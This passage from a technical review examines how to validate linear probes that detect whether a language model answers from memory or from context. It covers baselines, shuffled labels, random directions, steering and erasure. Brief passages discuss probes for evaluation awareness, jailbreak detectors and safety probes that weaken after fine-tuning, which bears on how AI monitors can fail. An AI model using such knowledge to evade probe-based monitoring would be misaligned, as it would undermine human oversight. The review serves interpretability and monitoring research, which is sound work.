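| Text-only and length-only classifiers | They score clearly below the probe | One of them matches the probe |
| A token, layer or model that cannot hold the signal | AUROC near 0.5 | AUROC well above 0.5 |
| Shuffled labels | The real AUROC lies outside the range of the shuffled ones | It lies inside the range |
| Control task with one random label per entity | The probe scores much lower than on the real labels | It scores nearly as high |
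| Random directions | The real AUROC lies outside their range, even after correcting for the number of layers | It lies inside the range |
| Matched pairs | The AUROC hardly changes | The AUROC falls toward 0.5 |
| A probe trained on the target data | It separates the sources much better than it separates irrelevant differences | It separates irrelevant differences just as well |

### Text-only and length-only classifiers

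A text-only classifier gets the prompt but not the hidden states. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026), which studies probes for unsafe prompts, fits three such classifiers with logistic regression on word or character counts, giving less weight to terms that occur in most prompts (TF-IDF). One uses single words, one uses single words plus adjacent pairs, and one uses sequences of three to five characters. A fourth method ranks the prompts by length alone. All four use the same folds as the probe, and the best becomes the baseline.

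*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) treats a probe as evidence of information inside the model only if it beats both a text classifier and a baseline that always guesses the more common class. The paper reports the probe's margin over the better of the two.

Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, examined a dataset that researchers use to test whether models represent being evaluated. A classifier that used only the counts of individual words separated the "testing" prompts from the "deployment" prompts with an AUROC of 0.993. The testing prompts were multiple-choice questions and the deployment prompts were real user requests, so the classifier could identify the class from words such as "choice". A classifier that used only prompt length had an AUROC of 0.595, so a length check would have missed the problem.

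A probe can also beat a weak baseline but lose to a better one. In *The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations* (2026), probes that predicted the strength of evidence behind medical claims scored 11.3 points higher than a classifier based on claim length, hedging and word frequency. But a full word-count classifier beat the probes, and adding hidden states to that classifier did not improve it for any of the 22 models.

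The known-fact probe of Aijaz and colleagues did much better against its baselines, with AUROCs of 0.89 to 0.95, compared with at most 0.58 for question length and 0.60 for the subject's popularity. The controls they list do not include a word-count classifier, so wording could still explain part of the score.

The classifier for knowledge source should get the same text that the hidden state can reflect. For a probe at the last prompt token, this is the prompt alone. For a probe at an answer token, it is the prompt and the answer. A second classifier that gets only the answer shows how well the answer predicts the source. A separate rule should check whether the answer appears in the prompt, as with the passages of Brink and colleagues.

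### Tokens, layers and models that lack the signal

A probe should score at chance on a token that comes before the conflict, as Tighidet and colleagues found for the first token of their prompts. If it scores higher, the classes already differ in some other way.

The equivalent control for layers applies the probe to the embedding. Aijaz and colleagues report an AUROC of about 0.5 there, but this shows little because chat prompts all end with the same token, whose embedding is identical in both classes. A more demanding control averages the embeddings of all the prompt's tokens, so that every word is included. If the probe can separate the classes using this average, the prompt's wording is enough to distinguish them.

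A model with random weights can process the same prompts through the same architecture, but it has learned no facts. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) trains probes on 100 such copies and compares them with a probe on the trained model. In one experiment, the probes predicted the latitude and longitude of places from their names. The probe on the trained model did only slightly better than those on the random copies, although by the final layers the difference was about 25 standard deviations. If random guessing had been the only baseline, structure already in the input would have been mistaken for something the model had learned.

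To use this control for knowledge source, the researcher keeps the labels from the trained model and fits probes to the hidden states of the random copies. If these probes score an AUROC above 0.5, the excess comes from the text, and only the amount by which the trained model's AUROC exceeds theirs can reflect recall.

### Shuffled labels

There are three ways to shuffle labels, and they test for different problems.

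| Labels shuffled | What the researcher repeats | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| All | The whole analysis, including the choice of layer | Leakage or selection on the test set, if the average AUROC is above 0.5 |
| Test labels only | The AUROC calculation | Whether the real AUROC is larger than sampling noise |
| Training labels only | The fitting, with the real test labels kept | Whether the real direction beats those that the same procedure finds without any information |

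If shuffling all the labels in a 32-layer sweep gives an average AUROC of 0.58, the researcher probably chose the layer using the test set. Bhandari and colleagues compared each test AUROC with the AUROCs from 1,000 label shuffles and called it significant only if it was higher than all of them.

Noël rebuilt published evaluation-awareness directions with shuffled labels. Each model's published score was the largest distance from 0.5 at any layer, whether above or below. Across eight combinations of model and prompt format, the shuffled directions reached 70% to 116% of the published scores. For Qwen2.5-7B, the published score was 0.190, but the shuffled directions averaged 0.220 in one format and 0.203 in the other. A score that takes the best layer and ignores the sign will be well above zero even for a meaningless direction, so zero is the wrong baseline.

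Shuffling the labels should preserve the structure of the data. If all 20 paraphrases about Nintendo have the same label, the researcher should shuffle labels between companies, not between rows. Otherwise the shuffled AUROCs will vary too little, and the real AUROC will look more exceptional than it is. If the examples come in pairs, the researcher should swap labels within pairs.

### Control tasks

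A probe can also succeed by memorizing which entities belong to which class. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) introduced a way to measure this for probes that predict a word's part of speech. Its *control task* assigns each distinct word a random part of speech, which the word keeps wherever it appears. A probe can learn these labels only by memorizing words. *Selectivity* is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

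| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Small neural network | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The two probes were almost equally accurate, but the neural network could memorize far more. Probes on the language model's first layer were slightly more accurate than probes on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but less selective (26.0 against 31.4).

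In the control task for knowledge source, each entity gets a random label. If Nintendo is assigned "context", every Nintendo prompt has that label, and the probe is tested on new prompts about the same entities. This control is useful only if the training and test sets share entities. If they don't, any probe will score near 0.5 on the control task, because nothing predicts the random label of a new entity. A split with no shared entities already prevents a probe from scoring well by memorizing which label goes with each entity.

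Shuffling labels across all prompts doesn't control for differences between groups of prompts. Mehrafarin and Konstas faced this problem because hidden states from early in a chain of reasoning led to the right answer more often than later ones. In one of their controls, they shuffled labels only among states at the same position, so each position kept its success rate. Probes trained on the unshuffled labels beat this control by an average of 0.28 AUROC on Llama-3.1-8B and 0.26 on Qwen2.5-7B.

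A knowledge-source study can shuffle labels within each relation or dataset in the same way. In the earlier example of two pooled datasets with 80% and 20% memory answers, a probe that only recognized the dataset would still reach 0.80 after this shuffle. An ordinary shuffle would lower that score to 0.50 and hide the problem.

*Probing via Prompting* (2022) disputes the reasoning behind control tasks. Its probe learned random word labels with 74.5% accuracy, although it had appeared to be the most selective probe in the paper's other tests. The paper points out that even when labels are random, a representation can still encode what the control task requires, which is the identity of each word. Most representations hold this information. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes a different measure, based on how compactly one can encode the labels given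 the hidden states.

### Random directions: Yen's experiment

Yen shows how misleading an AUROC can be without a comparison to arbitrary directions. Some fact-checking systems use a language model to split a passage into short claims, and the model may replace facts in the passage with ones it remembers. Yen gave Qwen2.5-7B biographies in which one year was wrong and told it to correct any errors it noticed. The model restored the true year in 108 claims and copied the altered one in 62. Both groups of claims came from the same source texts and instruction, so they differ in whether the year came from memory or from context.

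Yen used logistic regression instead of LDA and trained the probe to detect knowledge conflict, not whether an answer came from memory or context. The training data were 852 hidden states, taken at the last token of NQ-Swap prompts with and without a conflict. Yen then applied the probe unchanged to the last token of each claim. For comparison, Yen scored the same claims along 1,000 random directions at each layer.

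| Layer | AUROC, true year vs. altered year | Upper limit for random directions | AUROC, text version only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.86 |
| 20 | 0.63 | 0.92 | 0.74 |
| 22 | 0.53 | 0.92 | 0.58 |
| 25 | 0.84 | 0.91 | 0.50 |
| 28 | 0.98 | 0.91 | 0.76 |

The upper limit is the 97.5th percentile. At layer 28, the middle 95% of random directions had AUROCs from 0.09 to 0.91. The last column shows how well the same probe separated accurate claims drawn from two versions of the biographies, which also came with different instructions. These two groups of claims don't differ in knowledge source, so the 0.86 at layer 19 suggests that the probe may be responding to the text or the instruction there.

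The AUROC at a fixed layer was stable when Yen regenerated all the claims five times, with a standard deviation of at most 0.025. But any fixed direction, even a random one, gives a stable AUROC on stable data. A permutation test showed that the probe's scores were related to the labels at one or more layers, with the smallest p-value the test could produce. Many random directions would give the same result, so this test doesn't show that the probe's direction is special.

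### Correcting for the number of layers

Yen tested 21 layers. With that many tests, at least one p-value below 0.05 is likely even without any signal, so Yen used the *Holm correction*, which multiplies the smallest p-value by 21, the next by 20, and so on. In one comparison at layer 18, the correction raised the p-value from 0.046 to 0.93.

For this test, Yen drew 2,000 new directions in each of three ways. Only layer 28 remained significant, and only for two of them:

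| How Yen drew the random directions | Corrected p-value at layer 28 |
|---|---|
| All directions equally likely (*isotropic*) | 0.02 |
| With the covariance of the NQ-Swap hidden states | 0.01 |
| With the covariance of the claims' hidden states | 0.15 |

With *K* draws, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(*K* + 1), so a test with too few draws cannot reach significance after correction for multiple comparisons. Yen's 100 probes with shuffled labels could give no p-value below 0.0099, or 0.21 after correction for 21 layers. Reaching the 5% level would have taken at least 419 draws. *SteerCheck* (Luo, Liang and Xuan, 2026), a study of steering, had the same problem with 100 draws and used 320 for its main test.

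No one would have picked layer 28 from the training data either, because held-out accuracy on NQ-Swap was higher at layer 20 (0.88) than at layer 28 (0.82). But the AUROC on the claims was only 0.63 at layer 20. Layer 28 is also the last layer, where the hidden state is closest to the model's prediction of the next token, and Yen did not test whether that explains the result.

The two errors in Yen's code described earlier could also have changed the conclusions. At layer 8, accuracy was 0.244 when pairs of NQ-Swap prompts were split and 0.56 when they were kept together. Yen had no random directions for Mistral-7B, so Yen did not interpret its AUROC after removing the duplicate start token.

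### Why random directions can score so widely

Sampling noise can't explain an AUROC range of 0.09 to 0.91, even with a test set as small as Yen's. If the two groups of hidden states, with 108 and 62 examples, had the same distribution, random directions would mostly give AUROCs between 0.41 and 0.59. The groups must therefore differ along a large share of all directions.

Noël gives a formula for this. For a random direction, the average square of the distance Δ between the classes is approximately

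‖δ‖² / tr(Σ)

where ‖δ‖ is the length of the mean difference and tr(Σ), the sum of the diagonal entries of Σ, is the total within-class variance. The AUROC is Φ(Δ/√2), as before. The ratio is large if the hidden states within each class vary little, or vary in only a few directions, compared with the distance between the classes.

Take a mean difference of length 2 and a within-class variance of 1 in every direction where the hidden states vary at all:

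| Directions in which hidden states vary | AUROC of the Fisher discriminant | Middle 95% of random directions |
|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 0.92 | 0.48 to 0.52 |
| 4 | 0.92 | 0.11 to 0.89 |

A random direction is almost perpendicular to the mean difference when there are 4,096 directions of equal variance, but often lies close to it when there are only four. The formula gives roughly Yen's range when ‖δ‖² is about equal to tr(Σ), which is plausible for a set of short claims about years, all from similar biographies. Yen suspects that the directions with the most variance happen to separate the claims, but did not test this.

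The formula gives only a rough estimate. On Noël's data, it predicted a typical AUROC of 0.570 at a single layer, but the measured value was 0.599. It also predicted large differences between models, but these differences did not appear.

Other datasets give much narrower ranges. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), random directions scored close to 0.5 at every layer of six models. In *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding* (2026), random directions gave effects within about 0.1 of zero, while real directions gave effects from 0.14 to 0.76. So researchers have to measure the range on their own test set. The average of the random AUROCs doesn't show this range, because a direction and its reverse are equally likely, so the average is always close to 0.5.

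### Which random directions are fair to LDA

LDA gives little weight to directions in which hidden states vary a lot. Those directions dominate the scores of an isotropic random probe, and even more so the scores of a random probe sampled using the covariance of the hidden states. Neither kind of random probe resembles one that LDA would produce.

Drawing directions from the covariance can also fail outright. *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts* (2026) found that a few coordinates in Llama and Qwen models are so large that almost all directions drawn this way line up with them. The paper solves this by first dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation.

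A fairer comparison for LDA is LDA itself, fitted to shuffled labels:

1. Compute the total covariance T of the training hidden states around their overall average, ignoring the labels, and factor T + λI once.
2. Shuffle the training labels, keeping the structure of pairs and entities.
3. Compute the mean difference δ\* for the shuffled labels and solve (T + λI)w\* = δ\*.
4. Score the real test examples with w\* and compute the AUROC.
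5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 at least 1,000 times per layer, and compare the results with the AUROC of the real probe.

Using T saves most of the computation because T is the same for every shuffle. The direction of w does not change, because T equals Σ plus a multiple of δδᵀ (if both use the same divisor), and the extra term affects only its length.

If the classes are Gaussian and Σ is estimated well, the classes are typically √(J/d) apart along such a random LDA direction, where J is Fisher's criterion for the best direction. For J = 4 and d = 4,096 this distance is 0.03, so the AUROCs stay within about 0.02 of 0.5, apart from sampling noise. Shrinkage reduces the number of directions that matter, so the range of AUROCs will be wider in practice.

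*What Would Falsify It?* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of comparison. Probes fitted to shuffled labels test whether the fitting procedure alone can produce the effect, while directions sampled with the covariance of the hidden states test whether any typical direction can. For LDA, the shuffled-label probes should be the main test, and isotropic directions should be used to check how easy the test set is.

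However, shuffled probes can be too strict a control because they may still resemble the real probe. Luo and colleagues built steering directions by averaging the differences between paired prompts, then reversed the sign of each pair at random. A quarter of the 320 resulting directions still had a cosine similarity above 0.5 with the real one. Four had a larger effect than the real direction, all with similarities above 0.80. When most pairs differ along the same line, the average after random sign reversals often still lies along that line, even with more pairs. A researcher using LDA can check for this by correlating each shuffled probe's scores with the real probe's.

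### Matched pairs

Matching removes a shortcut by balancing it across the two classes. The simplest version resamples the test set so that both classes have the same distribution of lengths. When Aijaz and colleagues did this for Gemma-4-31B, the AUROC of their known-fact probe fell from 0.890 on the full set to 0.831, so length explains at most a small part of the result. The same method works for entity fame.

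A stricter control computes the AUROC only among examples that share a question. *A Heckler in the Hidden State* (2026) does this for probes that predict whether a model's attempt at a problem will pass, and also subtracts each problem's average hidden state before fitting. A test of knowledge source could sample several answers to one prompt and compare those that come from memory with those that come from the passage. The probe would then have to read the hidden state at an answer token, because the hidden states over the prompt would be identical.

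The two classes also need matched wording, because a probe's direction can depend heavily on it. Noël placed the same tasks in differently worded descriptions of an evaluation or of normal use. Directions from two halves of the tasks with the same wording had a cosine similarity of 0.9995, but directions from different wordings averaged 0.37. A probe fitted with one instruction, such as "answer from the document", may therefore depend a good deal on that instruction's wording. Using several instructions, each with examples of both classes, reduces this risk more than adding questions does.

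Yen's comparison of restored and copied years matched source text and instruction, but every claim involved a conflict. Yen therefore tried a second contrast without conflicts, in which the model received vague biographies and an instruction to fill in details. In 308 claims the model restated the biography, and in 157 it added a detail from memory that the biography did not contradict. The probe's best AUROC was 0.70, and its AUROC at layer 28 was 0.67. Neither was significant after correction.

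Yen takes this as a sign that the 0.98 at layer 28 reflects more than a difference between copying and recalling, though the claims also differ in content. The result is discouraging for detecting knowledge source, because this probe did worst on passages that do not contradict the model, and most retrieved passages are of this kind.

### A probe trained on the target data

When a probe is trained on one dataset and tested on another, a second probe trained and cross-validated on the test domain shows how well a linear probe could do there.

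At every layer, Yen's directly trained probes reached AUROCs of 0.98 to 1.00 on restored and copied years and 1.00 on the contrast between the two text versions. Almost any difference between groups of claims was therefore easy to find in the hidden states, so a near-perfect score on these data is not evidence of a special representation of memory. A language model that only compared the text of each claim with the biography also reached 0.998.

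On the contrast without a conflict, the directly trained probes reached 0.93 to 0.96, so the hidden states did contain the information. The transferred probe reached 0.70 because the direction it had learned from NQ-Swap did not match the one that separated these claims. If a directly trained probe had also been near 0.5, the wrong layer, the wrong token or bad labels would have been likelier explanations.

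### When controls are too strict

These controls can reject a probe that would work well in practice. Models probably answer from memory more often when the subject is famous or the question is phrased in a common way, so a monitor that uses those cues will often be right. Matching removes the cues from the test set, but they remain in the traffic the monitor handles. A probe might have an AUROC of 0.90 on ordinary traffic and 0.65 on matched pairs, and the first number better predicts how well the probe will work as long as the traffic stays the same.

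If the fitted direction does no better than random directions, its AUROC gives no reason to prefer it to them. The hidden states may still contain plenty of information about the source if many directions separate the classes.

Surface cues are enough for some detectors. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) reports AUROCs of 0.90 to 0.98 for toxicity and jailbreak detection from word patterns alone. If a word-count classifier does as well as a cue-based probe on the same traffic, the classifier is the better choice because it takes less compute and works with models whose hidden states are not available.

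The main risk with shortcuts is that they can stop working when the inputs change. Bhandari and colleagues compared neural-network probes trained on ordinary "correct" and "incorrect" labels, which allow shortcuts such as answer length, with probes trained on balanced labels that prevent them. On new questions from the training dataset, the ordinary probes did better for two of three models. On two other datasets, the balanced probes did better in five of six comparisons. For Gemma-2-2b, the ordinary probe's score fell from 0.769 to 0.654 on one of these datasets, while the balanced probe's fell only from 0.759 to 0.745. The two kinds of probe also used different tokens, so the labels may not account for the whole difference.

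## What a high AUROC shows about the model's internal representation

Suppose an LDA probe for knowledge source reaches an AUROC of 0.95 on new facts and passes the controls for shortcuts and chance. It is tempting to conclude that the model has a "memory direction" and uses it to choose between Kyoto and Osaka. That conclusion contains four claims, roughly in order of strength, and each needs different evidence:

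| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| The source can be decoded from the hidden state | An AUROC above chance on held-out examples, after controls |
| It lies along one direction | One direction works for different kinds of facts and passages, and probes that combine several directions do no better |
| The direction is stable | It still works, without refitting, on new wordings, datasets and versions of the model |
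| The model uses the direction to choose its answer | Changing the hidden state along it switches answers between memory and context, more than equally strong changes along other directions |

A held-out AUROC supports only the claim about decoding. It doesn't support the claim about one direction, because a linear probe returns one direction however the model represents the distinction. The difference between two class means is always a single vector, even when the classes differ in several ways. For example, memory answers might differ from context answers in the subject's fame, in whether the answer repeats a word from the prompt, and in whether the passage supports it. The mean difference δ would then be the sum of three unrelated differences. Removing δ would still leave linear probes at chance, as it did for hallucinations in *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*.

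A low AUROC doesn't show that the model ignores the information, either. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examined image models that count objects. Probes could decode the count only weakly from the tokens that cover the objects, but replacing those tokens' states with states from another image affected the model's answer. In the middle layers, probes decoded the count with about 90% accuracy from the token that summarizes the image, but replacing that token's state did not change the answer.

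### The LDA direction as a filter

A *filter* is a set of weights that extracts a signal from noisy measurements. A *pattern* is the way the measurements change when the signal changes. The LDA direction w is a filter, and the mean difference δ is the corresponding pattern. The two can be very different, because the filter also depends on the noise in each coordinate and on the correlations between coordinates.

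Multiplying the filter by the covariance recovers the pattern. Since w = Σ⁻¹δ, it follows that Σw = δ. In the two-dimensional example with δ = (1, 1) and Σ = diag(4, 0.25):

- filter: w = (0.25, 4)
- pattern: Σw = (4 × 0.25, 0.25 × 4) = (1, 1)

Memory and context answers differ equally in both coordinates, but w gives the second 16 times as much weight because it is less noisy. The weights in w therefore don't measure how much the answers differ in each coordinate. In the example with correlated coordinates, w is proportional to (1, −0.8), and multiplying this vector by Σ gives (0.36, 0), which correctly shows a difference only in the first coordinate.

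The covariance of all the hidden states, computed without labels, gives the same pattern up to a factor. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, by Sadeghi and Becker, takes this rule from research on brain imaging:

Tw = (1 + π₁π₀ δᵀΣ⁻¹δ) δ

T is the total covariance, and π₁ and π₀ are the class proportions. With equally sized classes, the factor in the example is 1 + 4.25/4 = 2.06, and Tw is (2.06, 2.06).

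With shrinkage, multiplying w by Σ + λI recovers δ. If there are fewer examples than dimensions and λ is close to zero, w lies almost entirely in directions where the estimated variance is zero, so multiplying it by the estimated Σ alone returns almost nothing. Computing δ directly as the difference between the two class averages is simpler, and anyone describing how the classes differ should report δ alongside w. But δ doesn't necessarily represent "memory" either, because it includes every average difference between the classes, such as differences in fame or wording.

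### Detecting a concept and changing it

If w is a filter, pushing the hidden state along w may not change the model's behavior much. Sadeghi and Becker tested this for truthfulness and sentiment, using a family of directions ranging from LDA to the mean difference. They steered three models by adding each direction to the hidden states, starting at the last token of the prompt. For truthfulness, they measured how much the log-probability of the true answer rose relative to that of the best false answer. For sentiment, they measured the shift from negative to positive words.

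Sadeghi and Becker compared directions at the strength where each changed the model's next-word predictions on 200 neutral sentences by the same small amount. Comparing them at the same length would be unfair, because stronger steering usually has more effect on everything. The table gives each direction's steering effect divided by that of the mean difference, so the mean difference has a value of 1. The best probes had λ close to τ.

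| Concept | Model | λ = τ | λ = 10τ | λ = 100τ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.21 | 0.74 | 1.00 |
| Truthfulness | Qwen3.5-9B | 0.25 | 0.80 | 1.12 |
| Truthfulness | Gemma-3-12B | 0.64 | 1.07 | 1.03 |
| Sentiment | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.76 | 1.21 | 1.29 |
| Sentiment | Qwen3.5-9B | 0.79 | 1.42 | 1.51 |
| Sentiment | Gemma-3-12B | 1.00 | 1.27 | 1.16 |

The best probe differed from the best steering direction in all six cases. Sadeghi and Becker repeated the comparison at ten layers in each model. In 59 of the 60 combinations of layer, model and concept, the best steering directions were closer to the mean difference than the best probes were. The two ranges overlapped in four of those 59 combinations and were completely separate in the other 55.

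The location of the best steering direction is less certain. The sentiment probes used full reviews, while the steering prompts contained only the first 24 words and an unfinished closing sentence. When both used the same text, the effect at λ = τ fell to between 22% and 54% of the mean difference's effect, and the advantage of intermediate directions disappeared in two of the three models.

The angle between the probe direction w and the mean difference δ explains most of the probe direction's weakness in steering. If the model's behavior responds only to movement along δ, the effect of a push along w is proportional to the cosine between the two. This cosine is 0.75 in the two-dimensional example but was only 0.25 to 0.46 in the three models. For the same side effect, a push along w could be only 1.3 to 1.5 times as large as one along δ, which is not enough to make up for the low cosine.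 An LDA direction's failure to steer a model is therefore weak evidence that the model ignores the concept, and a steering test should also include the mean difference.

Two earlier studies, on older models, found that accurate probes can be poor tools for intervention. In 2023, Marks and Tegmark trained truth probes on statements about cities, then used the probes' directions to push Llama-2 models to treat false Spanish translations as true and true ones as false. On their scale, 0 means no effect and 1 means the model labelled false statements "true" as confidently as true ones. In the 13-billion-parameter model, the mean-difference direction scored 0.77 and the logistic regression direction 0.13, although the two probes were similarly accurate on these translations. In the 70-billion-parameter model, the scores were nearly equal, at 0.58 and 0.55.

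Arora, Jurafsky and Potts (2024), in *CausalGym*, tested LDA itself. Their 29 tasks use sentence pairs such as "The author near the senators" and "The authors near the senators", which call for "is" and "are". They replaced one sentence's component along a direction with the other's, and measured how far this shifted the next-word odds toward the other sentence's continuation. The table gives the average log odds-ratios for the smallest and largest Pythia models they tested.

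| Direction | Pythia-14M | Pythia-6.9B |
|---|---|---|
| Learned from its effect on the output | 3.94 | 9.95 |
| Logistic regression | 1.16 | 3.42 |
| Mean difference | 1.04 | 2.91 |
| LDA | 0.11 | 0.27 |
| Random | 0.03 | 0.01 |

LDA barely outperformed a random direction. Estimation error in the covariance matrix is one possible reason, since each direction came from 400 examples and the larger model's hidden states have 4,096 dimensions. But LDA did almost as badly on the smallest model, whose hidden states have only 128 dimensions.

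Part of the explanation is probably that replacing the component along w moves the average state only part of the way from one class to the other. Measured along δ, that fraction is the square of the cosine between w and δ, which is 56% in the two-dimensional example and 6% at a cosine of 0.25. This can't be the full explanation, because logistic regression beat the mean difference here, the opposite of what Marks and Tegmark found.

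A probe can also mix information the model uses with information it doesn't. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, divided a truth probe for Gemma-2-9B into parts with a *sparse autoencoder*, a network that rewrites each hidden state as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. They made two ranked lists of the features, one by alignment with the probe and one by how strongly the model's answer responded to small changes in them. Only about 12% of the top features appeared on both lists. Removing these shared features flipped the model's true-or-false answer in 13% to 27% of cases, depending on how many were removed. Removing features on only the probe list flipped 6%, and removing random features flipped 1%.

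The higher figure arises partly because the researchers had selected those features for their influence on the answer. The 6% is more informative because these features matched the probe closely, and removing them changed the probe's score more than removing the shared ones did, but seldom changed the answer.

### Whether the direction is stable

*Beyond Fixed Directions* (Nabi, 2026) tested stability on a related contrast, reasoning versus factual recall. The 400 prompts were math problems and trivia questions, labeled by type of task rather than by where the answer came from. In Qwen3-0.6B, the mean difference at one layer separated the two types with an AUROC of 1.00. A classifier using only word frequencies reached 0.991, so a probe could score nearly as high without detecting anything about reasoning.

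Nabi also found that a logistic regression with all 1,024 weights did no better than the mean difference, and took this as evidence that one direction is enough. However, a logistic regression score is also a projection onto one direction, so the comparison shows only that the mean difference was good enough. Testing whether one direction suffices would require a probe that can combine several. Both scores were also 1.00, so a better probe could not have shown an advantage. In the middle layers, the two directions both separated the classes almost perfectly despite a cosine similarity as low as 0.73, so the data did not single out one direction.

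Nabi then compared the model with a version trained with reinforcement learning on math problems. A newly fitted direction again reached an AUROC of 1.00, but its cosine similarity with the old direction averaged 0.45 across layers and fell to 0.17 around layer 15. The new version still encoded the information, but the direction that separated the classes had changed considerably.

A low cosine can also come from estimation noise. Suppose the true mean difference has a length of 2, and the hidden states have a variance of 1 in each of 4,096 directions. With 1,000 examples per class, the expected squared length of the estimation error is 4,096 × 2/1,000 = 8.2. Estimates from two separate samples would then have an average cosine of about 4/(4 + 8.2) = 0.33, even though both samples come from the same model and have the same true direction. The cosine between directions estimated from two halves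 of the same data gives a baseline for how much noise alone lowers the cosine.

Applying the old direction to the new model is a more direct test than measuring the cosine between the old and new directions, because two directions with a cosine of 0.45 might both rank the examples well. Duan did this with safety probes, many of which got worse after fine-tuning. Nobody appears to have done the same for knowledge source.

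### Steering between copying and recall

Several studies have intervened on whether a model answers from memory or from context, mostly with mean differences or directions learned from the model's output. In *To Copy or Not to Copy*, Farahani, Penzkofer and Johansson (2026) built their direction from 7,642 facts in 27 relations. For each fact, they wrote a relevant and an irrelevant sentence containing the same false answer. For a ridge in Antarctica, the relevant sentence places it in the Americas, and the irrelevant one says that the Americas have become a popular source of heirloom seeds. Their vector is the model's average state with irrelevant sentences minus its average state with relevant ones, so adding it should favor memory and subtracting it should favor context.

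They tried to switch each model from context to memory and from memory to context, using questions it could answer from either source depending on the prompt. To induce recall, they started from authoritative false statements that the model normally copied, and to induce copying, they started from vague sentences that it normally ignored. The success rates below are for the best layer on PopQA.

| | From copying to recall | From recall to copying |
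|---|---|---|
| Multiple of the vector added | +30 | −3 |
| Success in Gemma2-2B | 66% | 34% |
| Success in OLMo-2-1B | 25% | 15% |
| Tokens where it worked | Only the false answer in the prompt | The false answer, the subject or the last token |
| Effect on fluency | Sharp deterioration | Little change |

Farahani and colleagues conclude that copying is easier to induce than recall, in the sense that it takes a push a tenth as strong, works at more tokens and does less damage to the text. The success rate was higher for recall, but the two rates come from different prompts and are not directly comparable. The researchers instructed the model to copy the answer from the context whenever it was there, and they acknowledge that this may have contributed to the asymmetry.

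The experiment shows that the model's states at the false answer affect which source it uses. Steering there reduced attention to the false answer, increased attention to the subject, and made the remembered answer more likely. At the last token, the same vector reduced copying but did not restore recall. This makes probes at the end of the prompt harder to interpret, because they may detect the result of a choice the model has largely made at earlier tokens.

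Minder, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It*, found a direction that, when changed at the last token, affects whether the model answers from the context or from memory. Their prompts contain a false statement, a question, and an instruction to follow or ignore the statement. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to obey these instructions, then looked for a single direction at layer 16. They swapped the activations' components along a candidate direction between two prompts that differed only in the instruction, and adjusted the direction until the swap produced the other prompt's answer.

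They then deleted the instruction and set the component to one of two fixed values. The fine-tuned model gave the right answer for both values on 83% of questions, compared with 95% with the written instruction. Using the same direction, the version without fine-tuning scored 73%, well above its score with instructions alone. The base model, which has no training in following instructions, scored 0% without worked examples but did well with ten.

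This is the strongest published evidence that one direction can control the choice between context and memory. But it is not evidence about an LDA probe, because Minder and colleagues optimized the direction for its effect on the answer instead of fitting it to source labels. Arora and colleagues found that directions learned this way can also make a model produce arbitrary words, such as "dog" in place of "he". The direction's success in versions of the model it was not optimized on is therefore more convincing than the 83%. The direction may also represent the source the instruction asks for, rather than the source the model uses when it isn't told which to use.

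Other interventions support the same conclusion. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) added a direction inside a 14-billion-parameter model whose prompt held stored records that contradicted the knowledge in its weights. Depending on the direction's sign, this made the model more likely to answer from the records or from its weights. No published study appears to have tested whether a Fisher discriminant fitted to knowledge source has any such effect.

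### What erasing a direction can establish

Steering shows that a push along a direction can change the answer, but a strong enough push may do so even if the model doesn't normally use that direction. Erasing the direction tests whether the model depends on it. *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (2026) reviews the main methods, including *amnesic probing*, where the key measure is the change in the model's behavior, not the drop in the probe's accuracy.

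Erasing an LDA direction by subtracting each hidden state's component along w usually leaves some of the signal behind. In the two-dimensional example, the only direction left is (4, −0.25), and a probe along it still has an AUROC of 0.63. If the model's answers did not change after such an erasure, the remaining signal could be the reason.

Subtracting the component along δ does make the class averages equal, but it also removes a lot of variation unrelated to the source. A method called LEACE, by Belrose and colleagues, equalizes the averages with the smallest possible change to the hidden states. For two classes it uses both the filter and the pattern:

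h′ = h − [wᵀ(h − μ) / wᵀδ] δ

Here μ is the overall average. The filter w measures how much of the signal is present, and the formula removes that amount along the pattern δ. In the example, this moves the hidden states by an average squared distance of 0.97, compared with 2.63 for removing the component along δ.

Even a complete linear erasure is limited evidence about whether the model uses the information the probe detects. If the answers change, the erasure may have removed other information the model needed along the same direction, such as how familiar the subject is. If they stay the same, the model may have a second copy of the information at another token, or a later layer may recompute it from the passage.

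Disrupting the use of context also doesn't necessarily make a model answer from memory. *What LLMs Do in the Shadows* (2026) disrupted one subspace of the hidden states by shuffling its contents between tokens. On NQ-Swap, the shuffling made the answer from the passage less likely, and it had little effect on separate questions that tested recall without a passage. But it didn't make the model favor the remembered answer over an arbitrary wrong one. Counting only context answers would have made this look like a switch to memory.

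A failed intervention is informative only if the method can work at all. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) tried to steer a model's written reasoning along the direction that a probe was most sensitive to. The researchers first tested the same steering at the point where the model gives its answer, and it changed none of 400 answers. They therefore drew no conclusion about whether the model uses the information the probe detects.

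A test for a knowledge-source probe could combine these precautions:

1. Fit w and δ on training facts, and choose the layer and strength on validation facts.
2. On new prompts with a conflict, steer along each direction and, in a separate run, apply LEACE. Count the remembered answers, the answers from the passage and all other answers.
3. Repeat the steering with random directions at the same side effect on neutral text, and erase random directions for comparison.
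4. Run the interventions on prompts where the passage and memory agree. An intervention that changes only the source should leave these answers alone.
5. Copy the whole hidden state from a prompt that led to the other answer. If this has no effect, the layer or token is unsuitable, and a null result for w or δ means little.

### Evidence for a real internal signal

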